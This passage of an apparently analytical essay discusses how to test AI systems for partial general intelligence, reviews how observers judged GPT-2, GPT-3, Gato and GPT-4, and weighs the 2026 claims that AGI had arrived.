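Some of the original mistakes are also hard to excuse. One problem is to work out how much Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. Instead, o1-preview calculated what he would have paid last year. Before testing two small models, Mirzadeh and colleagues showed them eight solved problems in which the right answer ignored the extra detail. These examples in effect showed that such details don't matter, but neither model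 improved.

Both sides are probably partly right. Apple's test seems to have mixed real failures of reasoning with unclear questions, and its scores don't distinguish the two. One way to find out would be to give people the same questions. If most adults also subtracted the five kiwis, the question would be unclear.

### People fail altered questions too

People are unreliable when a familiar problem looks different. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards showing, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back, you have to turn over A and 7, but most people get this wrong.

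Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be at least 18. Each card has a drink on one side and the drinker's age on the other, and the visible sides show beer, cola, 25 and 16. Most people correctly choose beer and 16, although the logic is the same as before. By the standard that Wu and colleagues apply to language models, most people's reasoning depends partly on familiar content.

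Wu and colleagues suspect that people could cope with the changed tasks given enough time, but they didn't test anyone. In *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders mention that a small change in wording can drastically change people's answers to an opinion poll, much as it can change a language model's answers.

Demanding success on every variant would also be unfair, because hardly anyone would have general ability if a single mistake disproved it. Someone who gets 95% of simple maths problems right has only about an 8% chance of getting 50 in a row right (0.95⁵⁰).

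Altered questions are still useful, but the drop in a system's score should be compared with the drop in people's scores on the same questions. If people's scores fall from 95% to 90% when a task switches to base 9, and a model's score falls from 98% to 39%, the model depends far more on familiarity than people do. If people's scores also fall to 40%, the new task is simply harder.

The kind of mistake matters as well. Schneier and Sanders argue that human mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, and that people who make them often know they don't understand the subject well. They write that language models make mistakes more evenly across topics and with complete confidence. If a model can identify what makes a product profitable but sometimes gets wrong what money is, an average score doesn't describe it very well.

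### What each safeguard rules out

Testers have several ways to make a pass harder to explain away. They work against different problems, and none of them is enough alone.

| Safeguard | What it makes unlikely | What could still explain a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | The system memorised these answers | Training on thousands of similar questions |
| Altered questions | The system relies on familiar wording, numbers or rules | A method that works for this kind of problem and no other |
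| Transfer to unlike tasks | The system has one narrow method | A large bundle of narrow methods |
| Learning curves on new material | The system has only a fixed set of methods | Earlier practice on something similar |
| Predictions registered in advance | Someone picked the most flattering result afterwards | A test that measured the wrong thing from the start |
| Independent replication | One laboratory made a mistake or gave hidden help | A flaw in the test that every laboratory shares |

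Cognizant's small model, which did well only on puzzles of a familiar kind, shows why transfer to unlike tasks matters.

Hawkins suggests two stricter versions of these safeguards, both taken from ordinary data science. One is to train a system only on text written before some discovery, then see whether it can make the discovery. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined the work of many earlier researchers and needed no laboratory. The system would get the same references as the human author and have to produce something equivalent. This would rule out copying the answer, provided no later text had slipped into the training data. But whoever chooses the references already knows which ideas turned out to matter, so the selection could be a large hint. The test is also expensive because it requires training a new model from scratch.

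He also suggests leaving a subject out of the training data in one language. If a model has read about chemistry in English but never in Swahili, a tester could ask it for a chemistry textbook in Swahili. A good textbook would show that the model can carry knowledge from one language to another, but not that it can work out any chemistry for itself.

In an essay in the same collection as Schneier and Sanders's, the AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik take their standards from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). They recommend starting with a definition, as SETI researchers did when they decided in advance to look for certain narrowband radio signals, which they believe only intelligent life would produce. Experts check any candidate signal against established criteria, including whether it repeats, and observe it from several facilities. SETI also has agreed procedures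 to follow after a detection, which emphasise transparency and international cooperation and are meant to limit sensationalism.

AI research could use much of this. Companies often announce a model and its impressive scores on the same day, before anyone outside the company has checked the scores. Agreeing in advance on what would count as a sign of general intelligence would also stop people on both sides from changing the standard after the results come in.

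The comparison with SETI has limits, some of which Begoli and Sadovnik mention. People build AI systems, so general intelligence will probably emerge gradually, and detecting it could take years or decades. SETI can wait for one clear signal, but a weak system may score only slightly better than expected on a few tests.

A more important difference seems to be that AI developers can read any published standard and train their models to meet it, whereas aliens can't read SETI's criteria and adjust their broadcasts. An AI version of SETI would therefore have to publish its criteria but keep the test tasks secret and replace them after each use.

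### One claim taken through the safeguards

Suppose a laboratory reports that a small, weak language model can learn a made-up number system from four worked examples. The model gets 20% of new sums right, compared with about 1% for guessing. The laboratory calls this an early sign of a general ability to learn rules.

Before testing anything, an outside group asks the laboratory for a prediction. The laboratory says the model will beat guessing on at least three of five tasks that don't involve numbers.

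The group then invents another number system, with different symbols and a different base, and keeps it secret. The model scores 19% on the new system, so it wasn't relying on stored answers. A score of 2% would have almost settled that it was.

Next, the group notices that the laboratory had chosen its four examples so that every digit appeared. When the group uses four random examples instead, the model's score drops to 11%, and people's score drops from 90% to 52%. Both lose about two fifths of their score, so the random examples probably just contain less information. If people had stayed at 90%, the model's drop would have been a good reason to think that it needed specially chosen examples.

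The five dissimilar tasks include forming plurals in an invented language, following a map with the directions swapped, and playing a new card game. Guessing would score 10% on each. On 1,000 questions per task, the model scores 18% on plurals, 16% on the map, and between 9% and 11% on the other three. Chance alone would typically move these scores by only about 1 percentage point, so the model does better than guessing on plurals and the map, but not on the other three tasks.

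The laboratory's prediction was wrong, so we should be less confident that the model has a general ability to learn rules. But the model can clearly do more than apply a trick that works only on numbers. If it had scored 10% on all five, it would look like a narrow system with an unusual speciality.

Finally, the group increases the number of examples from 4 to 64. On the map task, the score rises from 16% to 35%, which suggests that the model is learning from the examples. If the score had stayed at 16%, the model might only have been using a rule from its training that happened to fit some questions. The group could then repeat the test with a rule that contradicts anything the model is likely to have seen.

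### What would settle the question for one system

Even after these checks, a sceptic may still argue that the system is a very large bundle of narrow methods. The most convincing reply would be to let the sceptic try to build such a bundle that passes the test. Goertzel and Wigmore thought that only such attempts could show whether a narrow program can pass a test.

The developers would first state what range of tasks their system is supposed to handle, and how well. A rival team would get the same budget and sample tasks, and build the best collection of special-purpose programs it could. Independent testers would then write new tasks within the stated range and give them to the system, the rival team's programs and a group of ordinary people.

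If the collection did as well as the system, passing this test would be little evidence of general ability. If the system kept most of its score on the new tasks while the collection fell to the level of guessing, and other testers got the same result with their own tasks, it would be hard to argue that the system merely fitted the test. A very weak system might score only 15% where guessing gives 10%, so testers would need thousands of questions to tell whether it kept that score.

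## How observers judged language models while they were weak

Nobody ran a contest like that for the first large language models, so observers had to judge them from a few benchmark scores and some striking examples. Several observers published their judgments, and readers can now check them against later models.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested it on tasks that nobody had trained it for. They expected it to have learned some of these tasks because web pages happen to include examples of them. One page quotes a man who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model that has learned some French will predict the end of that sentence better.

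GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 at answering questions about a document, matching or beating three of four systems trained on over 127,000 examples of the task. It was much worse at translation. It scored 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2's summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random.

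The researchers also trained smaller versions. One test was to guess the last word of a passage, using words that people can guess only if they have read well back into the text:

| Parameters | Last words guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 117 million | 46% |
| 345 million | 55% |
| 762 million | 60% |
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 63% |

GPT-2 impressed the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), he argued that a model of language has to include a model of the world, and that GPT-2 had a rudimentary understanding of the American Civil War. He also noticed how bad the details were. In a *Lord of the Rings* battle it wrote, Gimli is in the thick of the fighting but takes no part in it. Alexander compared this to a dream and suggested that GPT-2 might be about as good as a brain running at 5% of its capacity, which is very close to the idea of a small fraction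 of general intelligence.

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin examined a GPT-2 news story about unicorns that have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. She pointed out that readers easily miss such mistakes when they skim, so an impression of intelligence from a quick read is weak evidence.

The best-known critic was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he praised GPT-2's fluency and its ability to stick to a topic, but argued that it had no idea what it was talking about. When he described putting one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 gave the total as 24. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark he had made. He wrote that GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than the 1960s chatbot ELIZA did and just had a larger database. He thought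 it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

Marcus was right that GPT-2 was unreliable, but a score of 20.6% could also reflect a small ability, if guessing would score close to zero. He noted that GPT-2's answers changed wildly between attempts. When asked what language a man from Delphi probably speaks, it answered Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic" on different tries. Marcus took this as a sign that GPT-2 did not understand, but someone looking for partial general intelligence would have wanted to know how often it answered Greek, and whether larger versions did so more often.

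### GPT-3 in 2020

GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but over 100 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. Its developers reported that it could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. For instance, they told it that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it used the made-up word in a sensible sentence about playing tag with a little sister.

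Arithmetic gives a clearer measure. GPT-3 got 34% of three-digit additions right with no examples and 80% with several. The developers searched the training data for 2,000 of these sums and found only 17, so the model can't have memorised most of the answers. It got only 9% of five-digit additions right, even with examples. As with GPT-4's sums in base 9, the examples may have brought out a skill the model already had instead of teaching it a new one.

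Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis*, treated this unplanned ability to learn from examples as support for the idea that models will keep gaining abilities as they grow. He thought it showed that AI researchers had no coherent account of how progress happens. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, doubted that GPT-3 was an important step toward AGI. In one of their examples, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" after a prompt in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

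Two years later, Alexander tried the critics' questions on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022). The model correctly answered five to seven of the nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks them. He gave it four and a half out of six on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had patched the model's answers to the famous ones.

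This comparison favours the newer model, because an older model had got all 15 questions wrong. Marcus and Davis had chosen difficult questions and dropped those that a game based on GPT-3 answered sensibly, without recording how many they dropped. If a model's answers vary between attempts, it will get some questions right on a second try that it got wrong on the first, without having improved.

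That can't explain everything, though. If GPT-2 had a 20.6% chance of getting each of the nine questions right, as on Marcus's benchmark, it would get five or more right on a second attempt only about 2% of the time. So the improvement was very probably real, although Alexander marked the answers himself.

Some failures came from the wording of the prompt. The newer GPT-3 completed Marcus's "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and Alexander points out that people rarely boast to other Americans of being fluent in English. When he asked what the first language of someone from Trenton most likely is, the same model answered English.

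Marcus accepted that the models were improving but saw no reason to think they had gained a model of the world. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander replied that GPT-2 was perhaps 100,000 times smaller than the brain and GPT-3 perhaps 1,000 times smaller, though he called this comparison irresponsible. He argued that if a tiny model reasons badly and a less tiny one reasons better, that is hardly evidence that a much bigger one will fail. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who beat GPT-3 by only 73% to 63%. He did not claim to know that size would be enough, and gave himself close to a 50% chance of being right about how world models develop.

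The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid these blunders. Even if they did, he wrote, that would not show they were approaching AGI. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate such writing. He thought this was because GPT-3 had no way to represent a user's intentions.

### Gato in 2022

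Google DeepMind trained Gato, a single network with about 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same weights. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks, though the "experts" were mostly specialised AI programs whose behaviour it had learned to copy.

Nando de Freitas, who worked on Gato, wrote on Twitter that "The Game is Over!" and that the remaining work was to make such models bigger, faster and safer, with better memory and more kinds of data. When asked, he said Gato was still far from passing a Turing test. Marcus objected that de Freitas was betting on scale, and that Gato had the same problems with reliability and understanding as earlier models.

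The number of tasks Gato could do is poor evidence of how general it was, because 604 separate programs could do as many. Gato used one network for all of them, which shows that one network can learn all these skills, but not that learning one helps with another. Gato's developers tested this by leaving four tasks out of its training. They could not fit enough demonstrations into its prompt to teach it these tasks, so they had to fine-tune it. Earlier training on other tasks helped with some of the four, but not with an Atari boxing game. There was therefore little evidence that Gato's 604 skills came from a general ability, even though it looked much more general than GPT-3.

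### GPT-4 in 2023

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft concluded in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that an early version of GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early but incomplete AGI system. This is the most direct claim on record to have recognised partial general intelligence.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" tested GPT-4 on new tasks because its training data might have included standard benchmarks. The researchers asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. They also removed the horn from the code, and GPT-4 put it back in the right place. When they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and placing the laptop on top.

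The researchers admitted that this method was subjective and informal. Marcus and others complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so nobody could tell how new the tasks were to the model. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the experiments on the same version of the model. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and some critics thought the paper read more like advertising than research.

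A few well-chosen examples can't show how often a system succeeds, so "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" was more useful where it counted failures. GPT-4 got only 58% of sums like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right when it had to answer immediately, using single-digit numbers, but it got all of them right with numbers up to 40 when it wrote out the steps. The researchers took this as a sign that it lacked a working memory and couldn't plan ahead.

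Wu and colleagues' experiments, published a few months later, suggest that both sides were partly right, since GPT-4 kept only part of its ability when a task's rules changed. Bubeck and colleagues had probably noticed something real, but their method couldn't show how much of it there was. The later AGI score of 27% was an attempt to measure that.

### How the predictions turned out

| Who | What they expected | What happened |
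|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2020 | Models like GPT-2 were a poor investment | Larger models of the same kind fixed most of his examples |
| Gwern, 2020 | GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race between AI developers | It helped to start one |
| Marcus, 2022 | He could find many reasoning failures within a day of getting GPT-4 | Right, but Alexander expected this too and refused to bet |
| Alexander, 2022 | A much better language model before 2030, by Marcus's own admission (97%) | Right about the models, whatever Marcus admits |
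| Alexander, 2022 | A model with few embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030, perhaps better than a ten-year-old (66%) | Still open |
| Alexander, 2022 | AGI will need no further change of approach beyond additions such as sensors and longer inputs (40%) | Still open |
| De Freitas, 2022 | Mainly scale and engineering remained | Still open |

The people who saw a step toward general intelligence predicted the next models' abilities better than the critics did. Pinker's remark also looks wrong now, since people use language models for email, articles and legal briefs every day. But he and Marcus also claimed that better answers would not amount to general intelligence, and no list of correct answers can refute that. Alexander himself wrote that someone could fix ELIZA's silliest mistakes one by one without making it intelligent.

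Marcus can also point out that developers changed more than the models' size. They added training on human feedback, practice at long chains of reasoning, and tools such as calculators and search engines. He was partly right if these additions count as a different approach, but none of the early forecasts defined the approach precisely enough to settle whether they do.

Many of the limits that critics emphasised have disappeared. Current models can count cookies, keep track of clothes left at the dry cleaner's and do long sums. Others have lasted much longer. In early 2026 Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, listed things that models still did worse than almost all humans, including:

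- managing a project that takes more than a couple of days
- navigating by sight
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat them
- learning from experience over more than about a week
- knowing how confident to be

Some of these may already be out of date, but every model since GPT-2 has lacked lasting learning. At the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that AGI would arrive when AI systems could learn continuously, according to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*.

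GPT-2 got some simple sums right and others wrong, and larger models got more right. But GPT-2 also couldn't learn anything permanently from a conversation, because its weights didn't change, and a larger model with fixed weights has the same problem. A limit that follows from a system's design may therefore be a better guide to what is missing than a list of wrong answers.

### Which early signs were worth noticing

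This later success doesn't prove that GPT-2 had its successors' abilities, just as a ten-year-old's being able to read doesn't prove that she could read a little at birth. The evidence has to come from the early system itself. GPT-2's translation scores are evidence of some ability to translate because they were already well above zero in 2019, but its answer about the cookies gives no sign that it could count.

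With that restriction, the most informative sign in GPT-2 was probably that it could do several different tasks without being trained for them, and that larger versions did them better. Going from 762 million to 1.5 billion parameters added about three points on the last-word test. An observer who assumed three more points for each further doubling would have predicted about 84% for GPT-3. GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% with them. The best sign in GPT-3 was how much a few examples helped it with sums it had almost certainly never seen.

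Fluent writing was a less useful sign of progress, because some people overestimated GPT-2 on the basis of it and others used it as a reason to dismiss everything else the model did. Gato's long list of tasks was also a weak sign, since the largest advances since then have come from models trained mainly on text, which began with fewer kinds of task but could transfer more between them.

It's easy to pick out the right signs in hindsight. GPT-2 is famous because its successors worked, and few people now study the systems from 2019 that improved steadily for a while and then stopped. Suppose five such systems showed the same signs as GPT-2 and only one led to broad ability. The signs would have been right one time in five, but anyone who looked only at the system that succeeded would think they were always right. Machine translation in the 1950s, the standard example of the first-step fallacy,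 also began with real success.

Four cases are also very few, and they aren't independent. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from the same company and share a basic design, so in some ways they count as one case. The signs may not work for a system built on other principles. Observers could improve the record by writing down probabilities before the next model appears, as Alexander did, and by including systems that everyone expects to fail.

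### Whether AGI arrived in 2026

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he gave no definition. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

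Huang had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked about an AI that could start and run a technology company worth over $1 billion. According to *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026), Huang said this was already possible, but noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. He put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) recounts that around the end of August he had called the AGI milestone senseless.

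Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These ties are a good reason to ask Huang for evidence, but they don't make him wrong.

The forum post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* had already announced the arrival of AGI when ChatGPT was new. It answered the objection that its examples were all specific uses by arguing that developers concentrated on such uses because they were worth more than an expensive AI that does many things badly. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a more careful argument in the magazine *Noema*. They compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow, unreliable and vastly worse than later computers, but already general-purpose because it could in principle run any program. On this view, a weak system can be an AGI if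 it is broad enough, so GPT-4's failures would count against its capability and not its generality.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, takes the opposite view. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, he told Roytburg (2026) that the models are astounding but definitely not AGI. He had asked GPT-5.6, an older model than Astra, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

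Halperin would look for AGI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise them by about one point. Astra's release hardly moved them, which is evidence that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon. But this test can't detect a fraction of general intelligence, because GPT-2 would not have affected interest rates whatever fraction it had.

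In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, analysts at the consultancy Forrester judge Astra by criteria they published in August 2025, a year before Astra. They credit it with building its own tools and with learning, although it loses what it has learned when a session ends, and they consider it weak at collaboration. Setting the criteria in advance was a good idea, but the first stage requires only effective work in a specific domain under close supervision. That sounds more like a capable narrow system than a general one.

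Much of the argument becomes clearer when the factual questions are separated from the choice of definition:

| Question of fact | Question of definition |
|---|---|
| How well does Astra play unfamiliar games with each harness? | Is the harness part of the system? |
| Does it keep what it learns after a session ends? | Does AGI need lasting memory? |
| Could it build a billion-dollar company without much help? | Would that be enough, and how long must the company last? |
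| How often does a person have to correct it? | How much supervision can an AGI need? |

Both sides already agree on some of the facts. Nobody disputes Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, and both Forrester and its opponents accept that Astra's learning doesn't last. More tests of these points wouldn't end the argument. The billion-dollar company is different, because no one has yet seen a model build one by itself.

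Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have at least set out ten requirements, including mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester's analysts object that several of the ten describe superintelligence, and most well-educated adults could not write such a screenplay. But a system that met only the video-game requirement would still have done something outsiders could check, whether or not anyone called it AGI.
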